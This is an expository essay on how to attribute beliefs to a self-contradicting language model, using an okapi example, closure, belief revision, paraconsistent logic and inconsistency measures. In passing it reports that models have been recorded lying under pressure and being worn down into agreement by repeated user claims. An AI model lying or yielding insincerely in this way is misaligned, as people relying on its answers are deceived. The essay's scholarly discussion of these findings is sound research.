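Kurt Konolige's deduction model, from 1984, is more precise. Each speaker has base beliefs and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, and she believes whatever she can derive with them. A speaker whose rules include modus ponens believes q if she believes p and "if p then q", but if her rules include no way to test for primes, she doesn't believe the conclusion about the herds. The interpreter has to find out which rules the speaker has. The model also assumes that all the rules are sound, so it can't describe someone who infers from the okapi's stripes that it is a kind of zebra.

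### Using one's own reasoning as a model

In *A computational model of belief*, Kaplan and Schubert (2000) attribute beliefs without having to list the speaker's rules. They take someone to believe a proposition if she can see without conscious effort that it is true, given what she has learned. Most people can say at once that Copenhagen is north of Rome, and will maintain that they knew it all along. But most have to work out whether the full names of Lincoln's and Kennedy's assassins are the same length, so on this account they did not believe the answer beforehand.

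Kaplan and Schubert imagine that each believer has a "belief machine", which one can tell things and ask things. To find out whether a speaker believes q, the interpreter takes a blank machine of her own, tells it what the speaker believes, and asks it about q. If it answers yes, she concludes that the speaker believes q. Kaplan and Schubert prove that this method gives only correct conclusions if everyone's machine works in the same way and meets three conditions:

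1. **Closure.** Telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
2. **Finite basis.** One could give a blank machine any possible set of beliefs by telling it a finite list of sentences, each of which it accepts without giving up an earlier belief.
3. **Commutativity.** If the machine accepts a list in this way, it accepts the same list in any order and ends up with the same beliefs.

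The proof shows that none of the speaker's other beliefs, including those the interpreter doesn't know about, can block the inference to q. By the second condition, some list of sentences would give a blank machine all the speaker's beliefs. Adding p and "if p then q" to the end of the list doesn't change the resulting beliefs, because the speaker already believes both. By the third condition, moving them to the front doesn't change the resulting beliefs either. A machine given only those two sentences already believes q, and it gives up no beliefs as it is given the rest of the list. So the speaker believes q.

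Kaplan and Schubert say that assuming identical machines would be accurate for identically constructed artificial agents and is a reasonable first approximation for people. It is a poor approximation when a person interprets a language model. A model trained on many lists of primes may identify 97 as prime at once, while its interpreter has to try the divisors. The interpreter could instead use a fresh instance of the same model as her machine, give it the first instance's assertions and ask it about the cud.

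But a language model may fail the other conditions. Suppose it tells a user in a new conversation that okapis don't chew the cud, then changes its answer when the user reminds it that okapis belong to the giraffe family. If it already believed p, its beliefs have changed even though the user told it nothing new, which violates the closure condition. If its answer depends on the order in which the user mentions the facts, it also violates commutativity. The simulation may then wrongly attribute q to a model that has never combined the two premises.

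### Reasoners who miss their own contradictions

Gutsche, in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, a workshop paper from July 2026, allows each speaker a different and possibly faulty way of reasoning. Her explicit beliefs are the ones she has stored, and her implicit beliefs are the ones she can derive from them. A closure function, Cn, represents her deductive ability. It takes a set of propositions X and returns Cn(X), the set of everything she can infer from X. It must have three properties:

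- Cn(X) includes X itself.
- Applying Cn again adds nothing, so Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X).
- Extra information never removes a conclusion. If X is part of Y, then Cn(X) is part of Cn(Y).

In Gutsche's example, Alice thinks that a certain restaurant is cheap and that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She also believes that Bob calls a restaurant cheap whenever she does, and that any restaurant he calls cheap is expensive by her standards. These four beliefs are inconsistent, since they imply that the restaurant is both cheap and expensive. But suppose Alice draws a conclusion only when it and its premises all bear on the same question. She concludes that the restaurant is not expensive when she thinks about her own categories, and that Bob would call it cheap when she thinks about his. She never combines the two lines of thought, so she doesn't notice the contradiction, and under the semantics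 she does not count as believing everything else.

The same treatment applies to a model that asserts all three okapi statements. If the function includes modus ponens, the model implicitly believes both q and not-q. It does not also believe that okapis lay eggs, as long as the function leaves out the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

But an interpreter who may choose any closure function can find one that fits almost any set of answers, which leaves her no better off than when she could attribute any beliefs she liked. She needs independent evidence of how the speaker reasons, for instance from topics on which its answers don't conflict. Booth and Nittka's method for reconstructing beliefs from a conversation also has to start from an assumption about how the speaker reasons.

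The table compares the standards on the breeding-programme conversation. The last column supposes that the model also asserts not-q.

| Standard | Attribute q? | Attribute the conclusion about herds? | After not-q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what was said | No | No | Adds not-q and nothing else |
| Full closure | Yes | Yes | The model believes everything |
| Minimal rationality | Probably | Not required | The model might remove the conflict |
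| Deduction model | If its rules include modus ponens | If its rules can test for primes | q and not-q, but not everything if the rules are weak |
| Simulation | If the interpreter's machine says yes | If the machine says yes without effort | Depends on how the machine handles conflict |
| Closure function | If the function yields it | If the function yields it | The function can contain the contradiction |

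### When the premises are only probable

All six standards treat belief as all-or-nothing. Closure has a further problem when a speaker is less than certain, and greater intelligence would not solve it.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, is the best-known illustration. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that probability is enough for belief, a well-informed person believes of each ticket that it will lose. She then believes, by closure, that no ticket will win, although she knows that one will.

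We could reply that her high credence is not full belief. This reply is less convincing in the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. A historian has checked every statement in her long book and believes them all. She also knows that books like hers always contain errors, so she says in the preface that hers does too. Her beliefs can't all be true, but she would be unreasonable to give up any of them. An interpreter who applied closure would have to attribute to her the belief that the book contains no errors, which she has explicitly denied. A chatbot that answers a hundred questions and adds that some of its answers are probably wrong is in much the same position.

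In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, where a proposition's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. The philosopher Ernest Adams made this result central to his work on conditionals.

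The loss is small for short arguments. If a coherent speaker has a credence of 0.95 in p and 0.95 in "if p then q" (read as "either p is false or q is true"), her credence in q must be at least 0.90. If both credences are 2/3, as they were for the earlier speaker who asserted all three okapi statements, her credence in q can be as low as 1/3.

With 20 premises at 0.95 each, the uncertainties add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the premises guarantee nothing about their conjunction. Its actual probability depends on how they are related:

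- If the premises are independent, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.
- If they say of each ticket in a 20-ticket lottery that it will lose, it is 0.
- If they are all true or all false together, it is 0.95.

The trouble comes from combining premises. A conclusion that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as that premise, so an interpreter can assume that a coherent speaker is at least as confident in the conclusion. When a conclusion needs many premises, the interpreter should find out how confident the speaker is in each one before attributing belief in the conclusion. If a coherent speaker gives each of twenty premises a probability of 0.99, her probability for the conclusion must still be at least 0.80.

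### Whether models ought to be coherent

An interpreter who applies the principle of charity assumes that the speaker ought to be coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether this norm applies to language models. They call something irrational if it falls short of a norm that applies to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if no such norm applies to it, as with a toaster.

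There is a good argument that language models, like toasters, should not be held to a standard of coherence. A model learns from text that contradicts itself. If it learned that text perfectly, it would reproduce the contradictions, so requiring it to be coherent would mean requiring it to learn badly. Humans, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when our evidence about it conflicts.

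Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models that have only learned to predict text, and they doubt that such models have beliefs at all. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing defective about falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. A purely predictive model's internal states serve to help it predict text. Even if those states represent the world, a false representation is not defective if it improves the model's predictions.

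Further training can change this. If human raters reward true answers, the model's internal states come to have truth as one of their aims. Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, so the model now has a reason to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could hold for a model that receives images from a camera, or one whose developers chose its training text because it was true. Text that just happened to be true would not be enough, because the reason to be consistent depends on the purpose of the model's states.

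This reply is weaker for real assistants than for an ideal one. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters may reward what they believe to be true even when it is false. Raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, so truth is only one of several aims. Ren and colleagues recorded models lying under pressure, which suggests that truth doesn't always take priority over the others.

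It is also hard to tell whether a model is failing to meet the norm. If it gives inconsistent answers about okapis, it may have reasoned badly, or it may have learned faithfully from texts that contradict each other. Hofweber and colleagues think the way to separate these explanations is to train new models on text whose coherence researchers control. They report from their companion experiments that a model's probabilities seem to track how incoherent its training data was, and that current methods of updating a model's beliefs fall far short of ideal Bayesian revision.

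Even if models ought to be coherent, an interpreter can't conclude that they are. A student who has learned both premises ought to conclude that okapis chew the cud, but may not have done so yet. The argument of Hofweber and colleagues gives the interpreter a reason to treat a model's contradictions as mistakes, but not to assume that the model believes every consequence of what it says.

### Credence from next-token probabilities

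The uncertainty bound is useful only if the interpreter can find out how confident a model is. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to do this that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probabilities it assigns to possible replies. Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(p) the total probability of replies that dissent. The model's credence in p is then:

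cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether okapis chew the cud, and it gives assenting replies a total probability of 0.60, dissenting replies 0.20, and evasions such as "I can't discuss that" the remaining 0.20. Its credence is the assenting share of the non-evasive replies, 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Using as(p) alone, which is 0.60, would put the credence too low, because an evasion is not evidence of doubt. Hofweber and colleagues also offer a shortcut that uses only the words "yes" and "no".

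They leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" so that they can compare how sure a model says it is with how strongly it believes. They also don't assume that dissent from p equals assent to not-p, so coherence remains something to test. A model may tend to say yes to both "Is it the case that p?" and "Is it the case that not-p?", in which case its credences in p and not-p will add up to more than 1.

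Why should a model that aims at truth avoid such credences? Hofweber and colleagues appeal to an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, who measured the inaccuracy of a set of credences by how far they are from the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, which takes the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. Take the earlier example of a speaker whose credence is 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't, and compare her with someone whose credences are 0.6 and 0.4:

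| Credences | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent credences are more accurate whatever the weather. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, while coherent credences have no such alternative. Anyone who wants accurate credences therefore has a reason to make them coherent, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that this reason also applies to models trained for truthfulness.

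The proponents of the Minimal Assent Connection acknowledge that it doesn't work for a model that can lie, because it measures "revealed" belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers.

The formula can also misstate how confident the model is. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely and has to answer yes or no will say yes every time, not seven times in ten. If training rewards a model for giving the likelier answer, its probability of "yes" could be close to 1 even though it would put the chance of rain at 70% if asked for a number. The formula would then treat a moderate credence as near-certainty. It might still rank the model's beliefs correctly from weakest to strongest, but the uncertainty bound depends on the actual values.

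### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, it may reach conclusions it would otherwise have missed. On Kaplan and Schubert's account, the answer then shows what the model has come to believe, not what it believed when it was asked. If a model denies q without reasoning and affirms it after a page of reasoning, it may have believed p and "if p then q" throughout and combined them only while reasoning. The interpreter should not use the second answer to argue that the model believed q all along.

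In Gutsche's terms, the model has acquired a new closure function. Her semantics represents a change in Alice's deductive abilities this way, and after the change Alice can detect contradictions she had missed and revise her beliefs. Reasoning therefore enlarges the set of consequences that an interpreter may attribute, without making it complete. But a closure function is an imperfect description of reasoning. Applying it a second time adds nothing, whereas a model may draw more conclusions in ten minutes of thinking than in one. A model may also withdraw a conclusion when it notices something new, which a closure function does not allow. Gutsche mentions that the semantics could use arbitrary functions instead.

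More reasoning isn't always better evidence, because a long argument may rely on many premises, and their uncertainties add up in the way described above. But a model that tests its claims against each other may become more certain of them or drop the bad ones. The interpreter should look at whether the model does this, not just at how much it writes.

The most defensible standard for a language model is therefore a limited set of inferences that the interpreter has seen the same model make, with the same reasoning settings, on topics where its answers don't conflict. She should apply them only when the premises are few enough, and the model confident enough of each, for the conclusion to remain probable. If a model reliably applies modus ponens to other animals and is confident of both premises, she may attribute to it the belief that okapis chew the cud. If it has also said that they don't,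 she still has to decide how to interpret the denial.

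## Logical methods for recovering beliefs from contradictory assertions

An interpreter who wants to know what the model believes about okapis can't simply apply ordinary logic to everything it said. In classical logic every proposition follows from a contradiction, a result that logicians call explosion. The proof is short:

1. The okapi belongs to the giraffe family, and if it does, it chews the cud. So okapis chew the cud.
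2. It follows that okapis either chew the cud or lay eggs, because an "or" statement is true if one of its parts is.
3. The model also said that okapis don't chew the cud. So they lay eggs.

Any other sentence could replace the one about eggs, so under full deductive closure a speaker that contradicts itself believes everything. To say anything more useful, the interpreter has to drop an assertion, weaken the logic so that the proof fails, or suppose that the model's beliefs changed between assertions.

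### Dropping as little as possible

*Reasoning with maximal consistent signatures* (2024) describes a classical and simple approach, which is to keep as many of the statements as can be true together. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent selection that becomes inconsistent if we add any of the statements left out. *Equipping sequent-based argumentation with defeasible assumptions* (2018) lists the subsets for a set of the same form as the okapi statements. There are exactly three:

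| Statements kept | Statement dropped | What follows about okapis |
|---|---|---|
| p; if p then q | not-q | In the giraffe family, chew the cud |
| p; not-q | if p then q | In the giraffe family, don't chew the cud |
| if p then q; not-q | p | Not in the giraffe family, don't chew the cud |

A cautious interpreter attributes only what follows from all three subsets. None of the model's own statements does, since each contradicts one of the subsets. "If q then p" does follow from all three, because every subset rules out an okapi that chews the cud without belonging to the giraffe family. But the model never said this, and it is a poor summary of what the model thinks about okapis. The method works better for statements outside the conflict. If the model also said that a breeding programme has 97 okapis, that statement belongs to every maximal consistent subset, so the interpreter can keep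 it.

*A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens, 2003) discusses five rules for drawing conclusions from these subsets, including the cautious rule, which is called "Strong", and two less cautious ones, "Weak" and "Argued". The "Weak" rule accepts whatever follows from at least one subset, so it accepts both q and not-q. The "Argued" rule accepts a conclusion if some subset implies it and no subset implies its negation. This avoids accepting q and not-q together, but in the okapi case it accepts nothing that the cautious rule doesn't, because each subset settles both p and q.

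Another of the five, the "C-Based" rule, considers only the subsets with the most members. All three okapi subsets have two members, so the rule excludes none of them. *Inference of Abstraction for a Unified Account of Symbolic Reasoning from Data* (2024) gives an example with the statements "rain", "wet", "if rain then wet" and "not wet". The largest consistent subset consists of the first three, so the rule drops "not wet". It would likewise drop the denial in the okapi case if the user in the first conversation had asked, "So okapis chew the cud?" and the model had said yes. It is odd for that extra answer to decide the matter, since it only spells out what the model's two earlier statements implied. The rule makes the result depend on which follow-up questions people happened to ask.

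*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) applies the idea of keeping the largest consistent subset to ordinary sentences. The method looks for minimal inconsistent subsets, which are groups of claims that conflict but would become consistent if any one claim were removed. It then removes claims so that every such group loses at least one. The method uses a language model to check whether the claims in a group are consistent, because writing a formal checker for open-ended text is often impractical.

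The judge has to look at whole groups of claims because comparing them in pairs can miss a conflict. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) gives an example with three sentences: if a couple are strolling hand in hand, they are walking together; no couple is walking together; and some couple is either strolling hand in hand or walking together. Any two of these sentences could be true together, but not all three, and the same is true of the three okapi statements.

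### Weighting the assertions

The interpreter could break the tie by finding out how firmly the model stands by each statement. Suppose she asks about each one many times in new conversations, and the model asserts p 95% of the time, "if p then q" 90% of the time and not-q 60% of the time. She can treat these figures as penalties for rejecting a statement and choose the situation with the lowest total penalty. Computer scientists call this a weighted MaxSAT problem. (*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes a version that also allows "hard" statements, which the solution may not reject at any price.)

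| Situation | Statements rejected | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | not-q | 0.60 |
| p but not q | if p then q | 0.90 |
| neither p nor q | p | 0.95 |
| q but not p | p, not-q | 1.55 |

The cheapest option is to drop the denial, so the interpreter attributes to the model the belief that okapis chew the cud.

*BeliefBank* (2021) applied this method to a language model's answers. If the model answered with confidence 0.9 that a poodle is a dog, overturning that answer carried a penalty of 0.9. A solver then flipped the answers that clashed most with the others. The system multiplied the confidences by a factor, tuned on a separate part of the data, to balance the model's answers against the logical constraints. *BeliefBank* aimed to make the system's stored answers more accurate and consistent, but an interpreter wants to know what the model believes. A flipped answer can improve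 on the model's own without being something the model believed.

For her purposes, the weights are justified if they predict which statement the model will give up. She can test this on other animals. If the model, when shown a conflict between two of its answers, usually withdraws the one it gives less often, she has a reason to use frequencies as weights for okapis too. Without such a test, a frequency shows less than it seems to:

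- It depends on the temperature setting. If each question has only two possible answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns 95%, 90% and 60% into about 99.7%, 99% and 69%. Near temperature 0, all three are close to 100% and no longer favour any statement.
- Repetition within one conversation counts for little, because the model's earlier answer is part of the context when it answers again.
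- A model can repeat a common misconception, or a lie that every version of the prompt encourages, as reliably as a sincere and accurate answer.

Adding the penalties together also lets the same claim count twice when it is reworded. *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases* notes that a system that adds weights treats violating two formulas of weight 5 as worse than violating one of weight 9. Now suppose the model also says, 60% of the time, that okapis do not ruminate, which is the same as saying they do not chew the cud. Accepting p and q now means rejecting two statements, for a total penalty of 1.20. Dropping "if p then q" has a lower penalty, 0.90, so the interpreter reverses her conclusion because of a synonym.

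Adding percentages is part of the problem. If we treat the statements as independent reports, each correct with a probability equal to its weight w, the most probable situation is the one that minimises the sum of ln(w/(1 − w)) over the rejected statements. The penalties are then 2.94 for p, 2.20 for "if p then q" and 0.41 for each denial. Two denials have a combined penalty of 0.81, so the interpreter still rejects them. But paraphrases aren't independent reports, and six paraphrased denials would outweigh the conditional even on this scale.

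The interpreter can avoid the problem by comparing arguments instead of adding weights. *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013) gives each proposition one weight for the arguments in its favour and another for the arguments against it. If an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, the argument for q from p and "if p then q" has strength 0.90, while the denial has strength 0.60 however many ways the model phrases it. The statement about 97 okapis is "free" because nothing the model said counts against it, so the interpreter can rely on it even if the model rarely repeats it.

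### Keeping all three assertions

All these methods reject at least one of the model's assertions. But a paraconsistent logic lets the interpreter keep them all, because in it a contradiction doesn't imply every other proposition.

The best-known example is the logic Nuel Belnap designed in the 1970s for a computer that answers questions from a database. As *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) explains, Belnap expected such databases to contain contradictory information on some topics and no information on others. His logic therefore records separately whether there is information that a proposition is true and whether there is information that it is false. This gives four values: true, false, both and neither.

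In the okapi case, let p be true and q be both. Not-q holds because there is information that q is false. "If p then q", read as "either p is false or q is true", holds because there is information that q is true. So all three assertions hold, while "okapis lay eggs" can still be plain false. The explosion proof fails at its last step. "Okapis chew the cud or lay eggs" holds because there is information that q is true, and the information that q is false does not cancel this, so it does not follow that okapis lay eggs.

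This logic also blocks inferences we would like to keep. The three assertions also hold if p is both true and false and q is only false, so q does not follow from p and "if p then q". The interpreter then attributes to the model its three statements about okapis, but not the conclusion that they chew the cud. That may be tolerable here, but she would lose this form of inference on every other topic too, including those on which the model has never contradicted itself.

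Logics of formal inconsistency, which Walter Carnielli and colleagues developed, can restore this inference. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) describes their main feature as a consistency operator, which controls the contradictions that the logic tolerates. If the interpreter marks p as consistent, she can infer q from p and "if p then q". As long as she doesn't also mark q as consistent, a contradiction about q doesn't let her infer unrelated claims, such as claims about eggs. She needs evidence for these marks, for instance that the model has never denied p. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) adds certainty weights to a logic of this kind, so an interpreter can combine this approach with the one in the previous section.

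*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, 2025) connects a paraconsistent reasoner to a language model. The reasoner sends the model a simple proposition, and the model returns one value for whether it could verify the proposition and another for whether it could refute it. A model that can do both for "okapis chew the cud" has conflicting information, while one that can do neither has no information. The MASK benchmark records "no belief" in both cases, although they call for different follow-up questions.

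A model that gives a sentence the value "both" might not believe a contradiction. Belnap's computer stores what people have told it, and we can describe its database without supposing that the computer believes any of it.

### Reconstructing a change of mind

People who contradict what they said yesterday have often learned something since. An interpreter can allow for this by giving priority to recent statements. *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences* uses this rule together with one that favours statements relevant to the question. If the model's denial that okapis chew the cud came last, she keeps the denial and the conditional before it, and drops p. If the denial came first, she drops the denial. So the order can lead her to a different conclusion from the weights, which favoured q. The order means little if the statements come from two separate conversations.

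Belief revision is the theory of how beliefs should change. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) traces it to rules that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1985 for a single new piece of information, and that Darwiche and Pearl extended in 1997 to sequences of revisions. Researchers in this field usually start from what an agent believes and ask what it should believe next. Richard Booth and Alexander Nittka instead asked what an agent believed at the start, given what it heard and how it responded. In their first paper on the subject, *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations* (2005), they mention two applications, dialogues between people and machines and court cases, where guilt can depend on who knew what, and when.

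Booth and Nittka (2008) gave the full method in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs*. It starts from an observation, a list with one entry for each piece of information the agent received. Each entry contains the input, something the agent believed after receiving it, and any propositions the agent did not believe at that point. For example, if the agent responds by asking whether okapis chew the cud, the observer may record that it believed neither that they do nor that they don't.

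The observer then assumes that the agent's state has two parts. The core belief is a sentence that the agent never gives up. The rest is a sequence of sentences, with the oldest first, and each new input goes on the end. The agent works out its beliefs as follows:

1. It starts with the core belief.
2. It goes back through the sequence from the newest sentence to the oldest. It adds each sentence that is consistent with what it has collected so far and skips the others.
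3. It believes everything that follows logically from the result.

An agent of this kind believes whatever it has just heard, unless that contradicts its core belief.

An initial state explains the observation if its core belief is consistent and the procedure produces all the recorded beliefs and none of the recorded non-beliefs. If any such state exists, infinitely many do, so Booth and Nittka look for the one that requires the fewest assumptions about the agent. This state has the logically weakest core belief and, among the states with that core belief, gives the agent the fewest beliefs before the first input, then the fewest after the first input, and so on. They prove that a weakest core belief exists whenever the observation has an explanation, and they give an algorithm that finds it.

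Suppose a user tells a model that the okapi belongs to the giraffe family (p), and the model says that okapis chew the cud (q). The user then claims, falsely, that an okapi's stomach has only one chamber (s), and the model says that okapis don't chew the cud. The observation has two entries:

- Input p, belief q, no recorded non-beliefs.
- Input s, belief not-q, no recorded non-beliefs.

In the best explanation, the core belief is trivial and rules nothing out. The sequence contains two sentences, here with the older one first:

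- If p and s, then not q.
- If p, then q and not s.

When the model receives p, it collects p and then the newer of these sentences, so it believes that okapis chew the cud and that their stomachs have more than one chamber. When it receives s, it collects s and p, skips the newer sentence because adding it would require not-s, and goes on to the older one, which gives not-q. The model has contradicted its earlier statement without holding contradictory beliefs. The explanation also predicts that the model will go back to saying that okapis chew the cud if the user corrects the claim about the stomach.

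The algorithm finds this state by turning the observation into conditional beliefs that the model must have had from the start: if told p, it would believe q, and if told p and then s, it would believe not-q. It first puts both conditionals into a single sentence. That sentence can't be true if p and s are both true, so the algorithm also puts the second conditional into an older sentence, which the model can use instead. If this had not been enough, the algorithm would have strengthened the core belief and started again. If the only core belief left is contradictory, it reports that there is no explanation.

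The best explanation may still be wrong, because the model could have started in one of the other states. Nittka and Booth (2008), in *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, call a conclusion safe if it holds under every explanation. To test whether it is safe to conclude that the agent held a belief, the observer adds that belief to the recorded non-beliefs and runs the algorithm again. If no explanation remains, the conclusion is safe.

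In the example, we can safely conclude that the model believed not-s after the first remark, because if s had been compatible with its beliefs, the model would have added s and gone on believing q. But the model may not have accepted p. It might have had a core belief that the okapi is *not* in the giraffe family, ignored the user's remark, and believed all along that okapis chew the cud. Nittka and Booth say that even under their strict assumptions "hardly any safe conclusions can be drawn".

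### Which assumptions hold for a language model

Some of these assumptions suit language models better than people. Booth and Nittka assume a complete record of what the agent heard, and a model's context is one if the interpreter can also see the system prompt, any search results and any hidden reasoning. They also assume that the agent doesn't learn a new way of revising its beliefs during the observation, and a model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. Nittka and Booth also mention that one can use the method to look for a single initial state that explains several observations, such as those of identical copies of a software agent in different situations. Separate conversations with the same model and system prompt fit this description well.

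But the method can't explain the original okapi case. The users there only asked questions, which in this framework give the agent no information and so don't change its beliefs. The model would therefore have had to believe p, "if p then q" and not-q from the start, and no consistent set of beliefs includes all three.

An observer may have missed some of the agent's inputs. Nittka and Booth show that if an agent hears the same thing twice and gives opposite answers, the observation can be explained only if the agent received another input in between. For a language model, this could be its own first answer, which becomes part of the context. The observer can account for this by recording the model's replies as inputs, but that doesn't account for random sampling, which can produce opposite answers from the same context.

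The rule that new information takes priority is also doubtful. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) argues that a model may receive the right evidence, acknowledge it, and still give an answer shaped by the interpretation it should have abandoned. Booth and Nittka's agent could not do this, because if it accepts a correction, it drops any earlier sentences that conflict with the correction.

Persuasion over several turns of conversation can also change a model's stance, according to work cited in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). Suppose a user claims that okapis lay eggs, the model disagrees, and the user repeats the claim until the model agrees. In Booth and Nittka's procedure, the model can reject the claim only if it contradicts a core belief, and a core belief never changes. So no initial state explains both the refusal and the later agreement,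 even if the observer missed some inputs. Nittka and Booth say the core belief could be allowed to change, which would allow for such cases but give the interpreter even more explanations to choose from.

They also assume that the agent is sincere, which the MASK results give us reason to doubt when a model is under pressure. Finally, they treat the agent as believing everything that follows from the sentences it has collected. Keeping those sentences consistent prevents explosion, but the procedure still attributes to the model conclusions it may never have drawn.

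In a multi-turn conversation, then, the method is best used to generate hypotheses. The interpreter can reconstruct an initial state from the first few turns and check whether that state predicts the next ones. If the model stops asserting q when told about the single-chambered stomach and asserts it again after the correction, the interpreter has some evidence that the model changed its mind for a reason.

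### How inconsistent is a set of assertions?

Some sets of assertions are more inconsistent than others, and researchers have proposed many ways to measure the degree of inconsistency. *Computing Inconsistency Measures Under Differential Privacy* (2025) lists several for databases. The "drastic" measure only records whether there is any inconsistency. Others count the minimal inconsistent subsets, the "problematic" items that belong to at least one such subset, or the maximal consistent subsets.

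The table shows these measures for the okapi statements, a flat contradiction, and a chatbot's 100 unrelated answers together with its statement that at least one of them is wrong, as in the preface paradox. The last row gives the highest credence that a coherent speaker could have in each statement at the same time.

| Measure | p; if p then q; not-q | q; not-q | 100 answers and "at least one is wrong" |
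|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic (1 = inconsistent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal inconsistent subsets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Problematic statements | 3 | 2 | 101 |
| Maximal consistent subsets | 3 | 2 | 101 |
| Highest shared credence | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The first two measures don't distinguish between the three sets. The next two rate the modest chatbot as by far the worst, although it has done nothing unreasonable. The last row matches our intuitions better. A coherent speaker could be 99% sure of each of the chatbot's statements, but couldn't be more than 50% sure of both halves of a contradiction. So a conflict between a few statements is stronger evidence of confusion than a conflict that arises only when many statements are combined.

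*(Neural-Symbolic) Machine Learning for Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) distinguishes formula-centric measures, which are based on the statements, from atom-centric ones, which are based on the simple propositions they contain. If a model denies q in ten different wordings and the interpreter treats each as a separate statement, the okapi set has ten minimal inconsistent subsets instead of one, although the conflict still involves only two simple propositions, p and q. Because language models readily paraphrase themselves, a measure based on simple propositions is less likely to overstate the inconsistency.

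A measure can also take the weights into account. In the approach of *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting* (2013), a set of weighted statements is fully consistent if some situation has a possibility of 1. A situation's possibility is 1 minus the weight of the strongest statement that is false in it. With the weights 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the most possible situation is the one where p and q are both true. Only the denial is false there, so its possibility is 0.40, and this is the consistency of the whole set. If the model denied q only 10% of the time, the figure would be 0.90. (For stated probabilities, the size of the loss from a Dutch book can do a similar job.)

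Most of the counts never fall as a model makes more statements, so a model that has answered a thousand questions will tend to look more inconsistent than one that has answered ten. To compare two models, an interpreter should ask both the same questions the same number of times.

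## What philosophers say a self-contradicting speaker believes

Two models can score the same on every measure of inconsistency and still differ in what they believe. Suppose a model tells one user that okapis chew the cud and tells another that they don't, and the interpreter finds no other conflict in its answers. The model may believe one of these claims and have misspoken when it made the other. It may believe each of them in a different situation, be somewhere between believing and not believing, or have no belief on the matter. Or the two users may have talked to different believers. Most of these explanations come from philosophers' work on people, and each predicts something different about the model's next answers.

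### One belief and a slip

A passenger who says "turn left" while pointing right has misspoken. She does not believe the turn is on the left, and will usually correct herself if the driver repeats the word. Kripke's condition that a speaker assent "on reflection" excludes slips like this.

Language models can misspeak because the software picks their words partly at random. Suppose two users send the same question in new conversations, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1. If one user gets "Yes" and the other "No", a difference in belief can't explain it, because the model was in the same state just before each answer. The interpreter then has good reason to attribute a single belief to the model and the "No" to chance.

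In March 2025, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, an exchange he reports in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Claude answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. The first answer looks like a slip, and it was one if Claude had the right answer in mind all along. But Claude may have had no view about which element was two places along until it wrote out the list.

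To call an answer a slip, the interpreter needs independent evidence of the belief that the answer failed to express. If she treats every false answer as a slip, she will never find a false belief. The model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" help only when one is much higher than the other. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, she has little more reason to call the "No" a slip than the "Yes".

She can ask the same neutral question, "Is that right?", after each answer. If the denial was a slip, the model should withdraw it but stand by the affirmation. A model that withdraws both is probably just backing down because it was questioned. Since a model may also defend a chance "No" once it is in the context, she should also start new conversations and ask questions that depend on whether okapis chew the cud, without mentioning cud-chewing. For example, she could ask whether a keeper should worry if an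 okapi lies down and keeps chewing long after its last meal. A model that believes okapis chew the cud should say no.

### Separate bodies of belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described a contradiction in his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He really believed each of these, so none was a slip.

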